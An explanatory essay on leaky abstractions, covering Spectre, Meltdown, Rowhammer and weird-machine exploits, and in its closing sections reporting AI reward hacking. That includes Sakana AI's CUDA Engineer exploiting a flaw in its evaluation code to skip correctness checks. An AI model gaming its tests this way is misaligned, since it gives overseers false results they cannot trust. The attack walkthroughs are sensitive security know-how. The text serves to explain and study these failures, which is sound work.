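# Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions and the gap between AI specifications and reality

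## What Spolsky's law says, and whether it is true

The law of leaky abstractions is a maxim of software engineering: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." The programmer Joel Spolsky coined it in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a post on his blog, Joel on Software. An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that lets people use it without knowing how it works inside. It leaks when a detail it hides affects someone who relies on it. Spolsky was writing about programmers' everyday work, but security researchers treat leaks as openings for attack. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that guarantees about AI systems will also fail at such leaks, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal tends to find whatever the guarantee left out.

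### Abstraction, specification and implementation

A computer file is an abstraction. The user sees a named sequence of characters that they can open, read and change. The machine stores those characters in blocks scattered across a disk. It also keeps an index for finding them, temporary copies that save time, and a procedure for recovering from a crash. All of this is the implementation, the actual system that has to behave as the abstraction describes. A specification is an explicit statement of what the system must do or must never do.

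In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), the computer scientist Butler Lampson gives an exact test of whether an implementation satisfies its specification. Every behaviour of the implementation that a user can see must be one that the specification allows. In set notation, this is C ⊆ S, where C is the set of visible behaviours and S is the set of allowed ones.

Spolsky's main example is the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules computers use to exchange web pages and email. TCP builds a reliable connection on top of the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data in small packets that can vanish or arrive damaged or in the wrong order. The sender numbers the data and attaches a checksum, a short figure calculated from the contents. The receiver uses the numbers to restore the order and find gaps, and the checksum to detect damage. The sender then retransmits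 anything lost or damaged. Spolsky compares TCP to a firm that sends actors from Broadway to Hollywood in cars that sometimes crash, and replaces each casualty with an identical twin, so that the film directors notice only that some actors arrive late.

Programs that use TCP can ignore all this most of the time, but TCP can't hide every problem in the network underneath. If the network cable is cut, no packets get through, however often TCP resends them. If a computer is plugged into an overloaded hub (a box that joins several computers to a network), only some packets get through, so the connection works but is very slow.

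Spolsky concluded that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." A programmer who knows only the convenient tool gets stuck when it leaks, and may need two weeks to find the fault. Better tools therefore make programming harder to master. As an intern at Microsoft, Spolsky could work from one thin book on C. A later product required knowledge of eleven more languages and technologies, as well as everything in that book.

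### Three ways to fail

Spolsky gives the examples in a single list, but different things go wrong in them. Three kinds of failure are worth keeping apart:

- A broken promise: the implementation does something that the specification rules out, or fails to do what it requires.
- An omission: the specification leaves out something that matters to the user, such as time.
- A wrong promise: the implementation does what the specification requires, and this was not what the user wanted.

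In Lampson's notation, a broken promise means that C is not a subset of S. Describing a wrong promise requires a further set, W, which contains the behaviours the user wanted. C is then a subset of S but not of W. An omission concerns what counts as a behaviour. If the specification leaves out time, a run that takes a second and one that takes an hour count as the same behaviour, so comparing C with S cannot reveal the difference. "Specification gap" is the general term for a difference between what a specification says and what its authors wanted or what the real system does.

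In most of Spolsky's examples, the abstraction leaves something out. Programs treat a computer's memory as one long row of cells, but the operating system keeps some of the contents on disk and has to fetch them when a program asks for them (a page fault). A program that works through a large grid of numbers row by row may therefore run far faster than one that goes column by column to do the same job. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, lets people describe the data they want and leaves the method of finding it to the database, but some queries take thousands of times longer than logically equivalent ones. On some servers, a query for records where a=b and b=c runs faster if it also specifies a=c, although that condition follows from the other two.

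Remote files provide examples of both omissions and broken promises. Network software lets a program handle a file on another machine as if it were on the local disk. When the connection is merely slow, the problem is an omission, because nobody specified the speed. A former member of Microsoft's Office team, writing on HackerNoon, describes a version of Excel that asked for a file's modification time after every save. This took almost no work for a local file, but on one kind of remote server it made Excel download the entire file it had just uploaded, in order to read a single 64-bit number.

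Remote files stop behaving like local ones when the remote server goes down completely. Spolsky's example is a mail system that looks in each user's home directory for a file with a forwarding address. If the directory is on a remote server that is down, the mail system can't find the file and doesn't forward the mail. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994), in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, had already argued that this kind of failure is a more serious problem than delay. They estimated that local and remote calls differ in delay by four to five orders of magnitude, and accepted that better technology might conceivably hide the difference. But they thought it was impossible to hide partial failure, in which one machine stops while the others keep running, without unacceptable compromises.

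Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET also had a leaky abstraction. It let programmers treat a click on a link like a click on a button, although a link in a web page cannot submit a form by itself. The framework hid this difference with a few lines of JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser, so the application did not work correctly for visitors who had turned JavaScript off.

The C++ strings are an example of a wrong promise. C++ libraries let programmers join two pieces of text with a plus sign, but "foo" + "bar" does not work, because text typed directly into a C++ program has an older, cruder type that the plus sign cannot join. The language behaves exactly as its definition requires, but its users would have liked a different definition.

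The sorting depends heavily on what the specification contains, as TCP shows. If the promise is that every message arrives, a cut cable breaks it. The current standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, edited by Eddy, promises less. It offers a "reliable, in-order, byte-stream service", but it explains reliability as detecting losses and errors and correcting them by resending, and it notes that TCP has no inherent means of checking that the other end is still there. Lampson distinguishes safety specifications, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness specifications, which require that something good eventually does. With the cable cut, TCP still delivers no garbled or disordered data, so it preserves safety but fails liveness. Lampson adds that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification.

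### Can an abstraction fail?

The programmer Michael Tsai objected to the law four days after Spolsky published it. Tsai (2002) argued in *Leaky Abstractions* that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, so it can suit a purpose well or badly but cannot fail. When the result is no good, either the implementation is wrong because it does not conform to the abstraction, or it conforms and somebody picked the wrong abstraction. On this view, Spolsky had chosen easy targets, abstractions in which everything is fast and nothing goes wrong, and the string example shows only that C++ does not define the abstraction Spolsky had in mind.

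This is right as a point about words, and it is the reason for separating broken promises from wrong ones. It is weaker as a reply to the law than it appears, because it settles who is to blame but someone still has to deal with the failure. Lampson describes a Windows 3 program, with perhaps ten million users, that in one call passed a wrong memory address to one of its own routines. By luck, the address pointed to leftover data that nobody needed, so nothing visible happened. Windows 95 arranged memory differently and protected more of it, so the program crashed. No specification had promised that the mistake would stay harmless, and the program's developers were plainly at fault. Even so, the remedy was a special check for this one program and this one call, added to the Windows routine that handles such crashes.

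Tsai's advice to pick the right abstraction also depends on there being one, and a decade before Spolsky, Gregor Kiczales of the research centre Xerox PARC explained why there may not be. In a 1992 paper that Embedded Artistry excerpts at length, Kiczales argued that every implementer must make trade-offs that suit some users and not others, so the interface cannot hide differences in performance. Kiczales proposed a second interface through which users could adjust the implementation. In a later talk, Kiczales (1994) gave the example of a spreadsheet made of a hundred small windows, which would probably be too slow to use even though it uses the window system as its interface suggests.

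### Can anything refute the law?

Another complaint is that the law cannot be proved wrong. The HackerNoon author, who accepts the basic principle, points out that one can call any abstraction that does not leak "trivial", and that "to some degree" is a broad qualifier. For example, a reader commenting on programmer Jeff Atwood's Coding Horror post *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* grants that one could prove an abstraction leakless by showing that it matches what lies beneath it one to one, but assumes that Spolsky would call such an abstraction trivial.

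Atwood's post opens with a possible counterexample, "bignum" libraries, which calculate with whole numbers of any size and give the same answers whatever multiplication circuits the processor has. The time they take does depend on those circuits, so whether bignums refute the law depends on whether differences in speed count as leaks.

One approach is to define a leak precisely and see what follows. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (Attiya, Oshman and colleagues, 2026) does this for data structures that several running programs, or processes, share. One of its examples is a max register, which keeps only the largest number written to it. Suppose the register holds the highest bid in an auction, and a bidder reads 5 and later 8. The specification doesn't imply that anyone bid 6 or 7 in between, but an implementation may reveal that somebody did, and those would be losing bids. If the object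 is instead a counter that goes up by one at each use, the same two readings imply that it passed through 6 and 7, so learning this is not a leak.

In their definition, a process p knows a fact a, written Kₚa, if a holds in every run that would look the same to p. The definition compares a run β of the implementation with the matching run α of the abstract object. The implementation is non-leaking if, for every fact a of the chosen sort, Kₚa is false in β whenever it is false in α. This means that a process using the implementation learns no such fact that it would not have learned from the abstract object.

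Under this definition, "all" is false. Attiya and colleagues construct a max register with an upper limit that reveals nothing about other processes' operations beyond what the specification implies. They also prove that a max register without an upper limit cannot achieve this if its components have finitely many states and every process must be able to finish regardless of what the others do. For stacks and queues they obtain a weaker guarantee, which allows a process to find out that an operation took place but not which process performed it or with what data. One could dismiss the successful cases as trivial, but that would concede the complaint. A more interesting limitation is that their model has no clock. A process can observe only its own steps and their results, so an object that passes the test may still reveal information through its running time.

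The law survives as a claim about omissions. For practically any working system, users can observe something that the specification leaves out, and it will matter for some of their purposes. A specification that covered everything relevant the user can observe would refute this claim for a given system and purpose. Lampson thinks this kind of leakiness is unavoidable in general. Specifications rarely say much about running time, and often the best available guarantee about it is a probability. They usually omit power consumption, sound and electromagnetic radiation too. All of these, including running time, can serve as side channels, which are measurable by-products of a computation that reveal information the abstraction hides. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors exploit omissions of this kind. The incompleteness is not a sign of bad work. Another commenter on Coding Horror objected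 that abstractions are meant to leave things out, as when a query language specifies the result of a query but not how long it will take.

The claim is weaker than Spolsky's slogan because it does not imply that broken promises are inevitable. Broken promises are bugs, and Lampson notes that machine-checked proofs can now rule them out for systems with thousands of lines of code, at considerable expense. Wrong promises are harder to rule out, because there is no further standard for proving that a specification is what its authors want. The claim also leaves open how much harm a leak does.

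Atwood's post is mainly about whether leaks do harm. Atwood is even more pessimistic than Spolsky, and calls virtually all good programming abstractions failed ones. The evidence in the post is not strong. A query written in Microsoft's LINQ took 827 milliseconds to fetch 48 complete database records, while a handwritten query for only their identifying numbers took 260. Readers of Coding Horror pointed out that LINQ would also have fetched only the numbers if asked to. But the argument does not depend on this example. Atwood proposes judging an abstraction by whether programmers are better off with it than without it, and with LINQ they were, despite its leaks.

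This is a good reply to Spolsky's complaint that the law "is dragging us down", and Spolsky partly concedes it when he admits how much work the tools get done. The comparison is between a steady benefit and occasional problems, such as two weeks of debugging or a slow page, that people run into by accident. The balance may be quite different when someone is deliberately looking for a leak.

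## How Spectre and Meltdown get secrets out of processors that follow their specification

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that let a program read data it isn't allowed to access. Both exploit omissions in the processor's specification and work even if the software has no bugs.

A processor's specification is its instruction set architecture. It describes the memory, the registers (the few slots that hold the values the processor is working on) and what each instruction does to them. The contents of the registers and memory are called the architectural state. A real processor also has internal state that the specification omits, called the microarchitectural state, which exists mostly to make programs run faster.

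This hidden state includes the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data so that a second read of the same address takes less time than the first. In out-of-order execution, the processor works on later instructions while an earlier one is still waiting for something, such as data from main memory, and commits the results in the original order. In speculative execution, it guesses which way a program will branch, continues along that path, and discards the work if the guess was wrong.

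When the processor discards the work, it restores the registers and leaves memory unchanged, but the cache keeps whatever the discarded instructions loaded. For decades almost everyone assumed this was harmless.

### Meltdown

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) begins with a toy example. A program holds one byte of data, which can have any of 256 values, and an array that fills 256 pages of memory, each 4,096 bytes long. At the start, none of the array is in the cache. The program triggers an exception, an error that makes the processor stop the program and hand control to the operating system. The next instruction would read from the page whose number equals the byte. According to the specification, the program never reaches that instruction, but the processor may already have started on it. If the byte is 84, the processor fetches data from page 84, then cancels the instruction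 and discards the result.

The registers and memory are now as they would be if the read had never happened. But when Lipp and colleagues timed a read from each of the 256 pages, only the read from page 84 was fast, because only that page had data in the cache. Anyone who can time these reads can therefore work out the byte.

In the toy example, the program already had the byte, but the real attack reads one from the kernel, the core of the operating system, whose memory ordinary programs may not read. At the time, the major operating systems included the kernel's memory in every program's address space and relied on a permission bit to keep programs out. The kernel's memory usually gave access to most or all of the machine's physical memory, including other programs' data. On the Intel processors that Lipp and colleagues tested, a forbidden read caused an exception, but before the exception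 took effect, the processor had fetched the byte and passed it to the next few instructions, which had just enough time to touch one page of the array. The attacker times access to each page to recover the byte, then moves on to the next address.

The fastest version of Meltdown read kernel memory at up to 503 KB/s, with errors in 0.02% of the bytes. It used an Intel feature that cancels a group of instructions without raising an exception. A more widely usable version, which let the exception happen and then recovered from it, reached 123 KB/s. Both leaked one bit at a time, because timing 256 pages takes much longer than the forbidden read. Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to recover passwords saved in Firefox. They could not read kernel memory on AMD or ARM processors, although the toy example worked on both.

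### Spectre

Meltdown works only if the processor acts on forbidden data before the permission check stops it. Spectre doesn't need this, because it makes the victim program leak data that the program is allowed to read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that receives a number from outside, checks that it is smaller than the length of a table, and then looks up that entry in the table. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor's branch predictor, which records how earlier branches turned out, predicts that the check will succeed. Then the attacker sends a number far too large, chosen so that the "entry" is a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory.

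If the table's length is not in the cache, the processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for it. Meanwhile, it continues as if the check had succeeded, reads the secret byte, and uses it to choose which part of a second table to read. When the length arrives and the guess proves wrong, the processor restores its registers. The chosen part of the second table stays in the cache, and its position reveals the secret, as page 84 did in the toy example.

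The bounds check in this program is correct, and a programmer reading the code would find no path that reads past the end of the table. Kocher and colleagues' unoptimised demonstration of Spectre read about 10 KB/s on a Surface Pro 3. Spectre is much slower than Meltdown and has to be tailored to the victim's code, but it worked on AMD and ARM processors as well as Intel ones. A version in JavaScript, the language used for programs in web pages, read private memory from the Chrome browser process running it.

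Another version of Spectre targets indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The processor keeps recent destinations in a branch target buffer and uses them to guess the next one. An attacker can train this buffer to make the victim jump speculatively to a fragment of its own code that leaks data when run out of context.

### Did the processors break their specification?

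Lipp and colleagues say that no security problem arises at the architectural level. The architecture defines what a forbidden read does to registers and memory. It causes an exception and delivers no data, and this is what happens in Meltdown. One could object that marking the kernel's memory as off limits also implies a promise that programs cannot learn what is in it, which Meltdown breaks. As with TCP, whether the processor followed its specification depends on what one takes the specification to contain.

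Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, go further and argue that such leaks are possible in any machine that takes shortcuts behind an abstraction. They worked at Google on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Their mathematical model has architectural states, σ, and microarchitectural states, μ. A relation R maps each observable μ to the σ it implements. Many μ can map to the same σ, since the contents of caches and predictors can vary while the registers and memory stay the same.

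The processor is correct if its results match the specification's. For every architectural run from σ to σ′, there must be a microarchitectural run from some μ to some μ′ with R(μ) = σ and R(μ′) = σ′. The two runs may take different numbers of steps, so the definition doesn't limit how long the processor takes.

Suppose a program receives one bit and ends in the same architectural state φ whether the bit is 0 or 1, but leaves a certain address in the cache only if the bit is 1. The two final microarchitectural states then differ, although R maps both to φ. If programs can observe only the architectural state, they can't recover the bit, and the abstraction is complete. But if a second program has a clock, it can time a read of the address and so tell the two states apart.

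Browsers tried to stop these attacks by giving programs a less precise clock, which slows the attacks down but doesn't prevent them. According to Mcilroy and colleagues, finding data in the fastest cache may take 3 cycles, and finding it in the next one 12. At 3 GHz, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks that programming languages offer typically tick every 1,000 nanoseconds. But if the attacker repeats the same sequence several hundred times, the small differences add up to a whole tick, and a coarser clock only means that more repetitions are needed. Using a low-resolution timer, Mcilroy and colleagues still extracted more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript.

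They also considered making the processor wait to cancel out the time its shortcuts have saved, but this would close the channel only by making the shortcuts useless. An optimisation is worth having if it makes programs faster by some percentage however long they run, so an attacker can trigger it as often as necessary. The argument assumes that the clock never drifts from true time by more than a fixed amount. If the argument is right, the conflict between speed and secrecy does not come from careless design in particular chips, and the only sure protection against timing leaks may be computation that always takes the same time.

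### Why a proof of correctness does not protect secrets

Engineers can prove that a processor implements its architecture, but Mcilroy and colleagues point out that programs may still get around security measures through side channels, because the architectural model doesn't cover them.

A proof of correctness establishes that each run, taken by itself, ends with the right values in registers and memory. Confidentiality depends on comparing runs. A secret is safe if an observer sees the same thing in any two runs that start with the same public data and differ only in the secret.

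If the toy example in Meltdown is run once with the secret byte 84 and once with 85, both runs are correct. Each ends in the architectural state that the specification requires and does nothing it forbids, so someone inspecting only one run would find no violation. But page 84 is fast to access after the first run, and page 85 after the second. The secret leaks because it determines which page is fast.

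The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty, to distinguish it from an ordinary property, which each run either has or lacks. Lampson's test, C ⊆ S, checks an ordinary property, namely whether the specification allows each visible behaviour, so it can miss a leak even when running time counts as visible behaviour. Suppose a specification allows a program to take between one and ten seconds. An implementation that takes three seconds when the secret is 3 and seven seconds when it is 7 passes the test, because the specification allows each of its runs, but its running time reveals the secret.

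*PROSPECT* (Daniel, Bognar and colleagues, 2023) defines the requirement for programs exactly. A program is constant-time if, for every number of steps n and every pair of starting states α₀ and α₀′ that agree on all public data, running it for n steps from each state produces equal observations, o = o′. The observations consist of the path taken through the code and the memory addresses used. Cryptographic programmers have long written code to this standard. It did not protect them from Spectre, because the definition covers only the steps that the program officially takes, and Spectre leaks data in steps that the processor takes and then cancels.

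### Three responses

The quickest response to Meltdown was KAISER, a change to the operating system that keeps almost all of the kernel's memory out of ordinary programs' address spaces. Daniel Gruss and colleagues had already designed it to stop a different attack, which located the kernel in memory. It also stops Meltdown, because a processor cannot fetch data from an address that isn't mapped to memory. Linux, Windows and Apple's operating system all adopted versions of it. Intel's architecture requires a few kernel locations to stay mapped. KAISER does not stop Spectre, because in that attack the victim reads its own memory.

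Chrome's developers first tried to repair the software. Mcilroy and colleagues put a barrier instruction at every branch in the code that V8 generated, which made a standard set of JavaScript tests run 2.8 times slower. A faster method added arithmetic that replaces an out-of-range index with zero, even on a wrongly guessed path. This arithmetic has no effect on the official path, so it is useless under the compiler's model of the processor. A V8 engineer later added a compiler optimisation that unintentionally removed some of these protections.

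These repairs also covered only some forms of the attack. In variant 4, the processor speculatively reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, and so works with the old contents. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," Mcilroy and colleagues wrote. Chrome then shifted its defence to site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes, so that a page reading all the memory in its process finds little that belongs to other sites. Designers of programming languages had assumed for decades that a language's own checks could stop programs in the same address space from reading each other's secrets, and Chrome no longer relied on that assumption.

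A third approach is to write the leak into the specification. Kocher and colleagues had called for architectures that state which parts of a computation a processor may reveal. Daniel and colleagues' design, ProSpeCT, does this in a formal model of a processor. Programmers label the secret parts of memory, and the processor tracks the labels through each calculation. While it is speculating, it blocks any instruction that would reveal a secret value. The model assumes that an attacker sees every value labelled public, the path through the code and the addresses of memory accesses. The attacker also controls the processor's predictions and the order of its operations.

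The analysis shows that the processor must sometimes discard work based on a correct guess. Suppose it guesses that a secret value is 5 and computes ahead using that guess. If it discarded the work only when the guess was wrong, the running time would reveal whether the secret was 5, so ProSpeCT discards the work in both cases.

Daniel and colleagues prove that a program on such a processor leaks no secrets through timing or microarchitectural channels if its programmers label all the secrets, make the program constant-time by the ordinary definition, and write secret values to public memory only when they mean to publish them. Their prototype ran compliant constant-time programs with no loss of speed.

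This is an advance because it rules out a whole class of attacks, including some on prediction methods that no commercial processor yet uses. The guarantee still depends on what the model includes, and hardware designers have to identify every instruction that might leak. The proofs leave out instructions whose running time depends on their inputs, although Daniel and colleagues explain how to handle them. They also exclude Meltdown-style attacks, on the grounds that hardware should prevent those separately. The theorem doesn't cover leaks through power consumption or radio emissions. An omission can still defeat the design, but the assumptions are now listed, so anyone can check them against a real chip.

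### Attacks in 2026

Commercial processors have mostly received piecemeal fixes, and researchers keep finding ways around them. In September 2026 the Amsterdam research group VUSec published an attack on just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. These compilers delete old code and put new code in the same memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that modern processors run the new code correctly, as the architecture requires, but do not necessarily clear the old destinations from the branch predictor. The attacker gets the compiler to produce some code, trains the predictor on it, and then gets the compiler to replace it with new code. The processor follows the outdated prediction and speculatively executes the new code from the wrong point, possibly from the middle of an instruction.

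VUSec built two attacks on the Linux kernel. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), they work on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration and extract the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. On an Intel machine the leak runs at 8 bytes per second, about a thousandth of the speed of the 2018 Spectre demonstration, but a password hash is short, so the whole attack takes three to five minutes.

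The month before, two researchers at MIT had got past Intel and AMD defences that clean up the processor's predictions before sensitive code runs. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that they exploited the few nanoseconds between the cleaning and the use of the processor, and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a team from the German research centre CISPA and KU Leuven found all the major Spectre variants on commercial chips that use RISC-V, a newer, open architecture. The team read kernel memory from one chip at 338 bytes per second. Existing software defences do not carry over directly to RISC-V.

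Omissions are only part of the reason defences fail. *SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence against Spectre, also attributes these failures to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and "unclear and overly optimistic assumptions." Some designers have become cautious about what they promise. *CCX* (2026) describes a system for running protected Intel applications on Arm processors. The system includes several defences against speculative attacks, but the paper says that absolute statements about such protection are nearly impossible because most hardware countermeasures have proved insufficient over time.

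Hardware can also violate its specification. For example, a memory cell is supposed to keep its value until something writes to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows, and an attack called Rowhammer reads some rows so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed with GPUHammer that this also works on the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. The flipped bits changed the stored weights of neural networks, the numbers that a network learns in training, and ruined the networks' accuracy. Even a sound accuracy test run before such an attack would no longer apply afterward, because the weights in the card's memory would have changed.

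## The hacker mindset, and optimisers that behave as if they had it

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm, a toy for keeping live ants. The box contained no ants, but it had a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone the buyer named.

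Schneier's security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, whereas engineers usually ask how to make it work. Another of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider failures caused by an intelligent opponent. If only one input in a billion triggers a leak, ordinary users may never encounter it, but an attacker needs to find that input only once.

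### Seeing through a system

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern tries to define the habit more exactly in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. A system, W, appears to be made of a few Xs but is really made of many Ys, which form a different system, Z. The hacker ignores the Xs, works out how Z behaves, and uses the Ys to change W. Gwern calls this "a sort of reductionism run amok". The difficult part is "unseeing" the Xs, because people spend their lives learning to see them.

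One of Gwern's examples is speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible. The game appears to contain walls, speed limits and levels that the player must complete in order, but all of these are values in the computer's memory. A player can overload the memory to cause errors that give the character unlimited speed or shift it into another coordinate system, which opens shortcuts to the end.

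Another example comes from Geoff Manaugh's book *A Burglar's Guide to the City*. The burglar Bill Mason wanted something from a hotel manager's office, but people were watching the locked door too closely. He broke into the suite next door, pushed aside the hangers in the closet, and cut through the wall with a drywall knife. The lock worked, but the hotel had relied on the idea of a locked room, and the leak was an omission because that idea leaves out what the walls are made of. The speedrunner's memory errors are more like broken promises, since the game's programmers would call them bugs. Gwern's definition covers both, because a hacker has no reason to care which kind of leak it is.

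### Must there be a way in?

Gwern also makes the stronger claim that such back doors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because the high-level properties people rely on do not exist at lower levels. If someone explains "permission" in terms of bits, and bits in terms of circuits, they eventually reach a level where nothing expresses permission and a current flows one way or the other. Gwern compares this to the physicist Werner Heisenberg's remark that atoms can explain colour only if they have no colour themselves.

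The premise is true, but it doesn't show that a back door must exist. The rule that a chess bishop moves diagonally doesn't mention the colours of the squares, yet a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every diagonal step from a white square ends on another white square. Programmers call a property like this an invariant. It holds at the start and every possible step preserves it, so it always holds. Circuits can preserve permission in the same way, even though permission isn't one of their components.

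The words "unless carefully engineered away" allow for this, so the claim is best read as describing what happens by default. Read that way, it is plausible, because most ways of arranging parts do not preserve any particular property, and a designer who has never thought about a property has no reason to expect the system to preserve it. The argument from invariants also depends on a complete list of the possible steps. Someone can pick up the bishop and put it on a black square, and Rowhammer can similarly flip a bit in memory without writing to it.

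### Hackers and mathematicians

Gwern contrasts hackers with mathematicians. A mathematician looks past the clutter of a complex system to something simpler and more abstract, and might restate a program in ever more abstract forms until it is obviously correct. A hacker would rather translate the program into its most concrete form and search every path for one that goes wrong.

The essay links to *Security is Mathematics* (Percival, 2008), a post in which the programmer Colin Percival argues that mathematicians already have the security mindset. Percival was replying to Schneier, who had suggested that the mindset is hard to teach, and answered that universities have taught it for centuries. The post describes a first course in rigorous analysis in which the average mark on the mid-term exam was 29%. The exam was all proofs, and a proof that misses one possible case is wrong. Percival argued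 that most security holes are also missed cases, such as an exceptionally large input or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment. Percival usually constructs a proof mentally while writing security-critical code.

This method is good for finding broken promises but less help with omissions, which lie outside the mathematician's model. Cahalan made this point about Percival's post, noting that real security systems, unlike most mathematical ones, are usually not closed. Spectre, which works on correct code, is a counterexample to Percival's view that the bugs a proof misses tend to be typing errors, which a little testing will expose. Percival knew about such leaks, having shown in 2005 that one program could steal a cryptographic key from another by timing the cache they shared.

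But a mathematician can choose a lower-level model, so Gwern's contrast is really between levels of description. Thomas Dullien, the security researcher whose work Gwern set out to expand, applied proofs to the level where hackers work.

### Weird machines

Hackers had used the term "weird machines" since a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, but it had no agreed definition. Dullien (2017) supplied one in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The definition starts with the machine the programmer intends, which has a set of states Q_θ and rules for moving between them in response to input. The programmer then writes a program that makes a real computer, with its own set of states Q_cpu, imitate the intended machine.

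A map α takes each state of the real computer to the intended state it represents. The map is partial, which means that some real states represent nothing. A few of these are harmless. The computer may be halfway through an intended step that it is certain to complete, whatever input comes next, and Dullien calls such states transitory. The others are weird states. Every real state therefore belongs to exactly one of three sets:

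Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

A programming error or a hardware fault can put a computer into a weird state, which is one the programmer didn't anticipate. The program keeps running and applies steps designed for sane states to the weird one. Since each input triggers one of these steps, an attacker can use inputs as instructions for a computer that nobody designed, called a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

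Gwern counts speculative execution as a weird machine too, but it fits Dullien's definition poorly because the leftover cache contents that Spectre exploits still represent a legitimate state of the processor.

### One server, two programs

Dullien tests the definition on a small password server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a stored password receives the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes n attempts should have at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining the defender's secret.

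The attacker in this test may stop the program once, at any moment, flip any one bit in memory except in the first seven cells (which stand for the processor's registers), and let the program continue.

Dullien wrote two programs for the server. The faster one uses linked lists. Each record occupies three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack on it goes as follows:

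1. The attacker stores and withdraws several pairs of their own until one of their records sits just before the defender's.
2. They flip the lowest bit of an address that points to this record, which raises the address by one. The program now reads the record one cell too late. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, the address after it for a secret, and the defender's password for the address of the next record.
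3. The attacker sends their own secret as a password. The program accepts it and deletes the misread record, which overwrites the defender's password with an address from its list of free cells. In Dullien's example, this is 12.
4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

The program executes all its instructions in order. The attacker succeeds by sending ordinary requests to a program whose data no longer have the meaning its instructions depend on.

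The other program keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. The array holds no addresses to corrupt, so a flipped bit can do much less. It can alter a password or a secret, set one to zero, or give two pairs the same password. Some of these results are still weird states, but they don't help the attacker. If the attacker knows a password, they could have withdrawn the secret and stored it again under the altered password without flipping anything. If they don't know the password, they don't know the altered one either. Dullien shows that an attacker who can't flip bits can match one who can by using at most 10,000 extra requests, which is very few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords.

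This result shows that weird states do not always give an attacker a way in. But the proof relies on a list of everything a flipped bit can do, which Dullien leaves the reader to check against the code. It also covers only a contest in which the defender stores a secret and never withdraws it. In the program listing, a withdrawal sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in its cell. An attacker could then flip the lowest bit of the password, making it 1, and send 1 to collect the old secret if nothing had overwritten it yet.

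Dullien expects most software to differ from the safe version. He writes that "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule" when an attacker has enough time to prepare an exploit, and that complexity helps the attacker. This supports Gwern's claim about the default.

### Optimisers that don't know the rules

Human hackers have to unsee the abstraction first. Gwern suggests that some optimisers have an advantage here because they never saw it. Unlike a person, an evolutionary algorithm or a cat walking across a keyboard has no map of the system to guide or mislead it. It has to explore the system itself, so it does badly at first but can eventually find things that no expert would have tried.

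The classic case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson used a chip with rewirable logic cells and an evolutionary algorithm that bred wiring plans, tested each on the real chip and kept the best. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells. Digital designers treat each cell's output as either 0 or 1 and normally use a clock so that signals settle before anything reads them, but Thompson provided no clock.

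The algorithm found a circuit that performed the task. According to the digital design, a few of its cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held those cells at a fixed value. They must have acted through some physical effect that the design leaves out. The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, as often happens when a system relies on details that aren't guaranteed to stay the same.

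Thompson's algorithm did not cheat, because Thompson wanted to see what evolution would do without a designer's restrictions. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI got a result it did not want. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia graphics chips, and the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code was slower than what it replaced. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check that their answers were correct, apparently by picking up correct answers that the evaluation had left in memory.

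This still fits Gwern's explanation fairly well. The language models may have contained information about what made a program correct, but the evolutionary search had only the score to select by, so it kept whatever scored highest.

### Optimisers that do

This behaviour is generally called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training. Researchers also use the term for cheating on tasks after training. Gwern's explanation fits those cases less well, because today's models do have the map.

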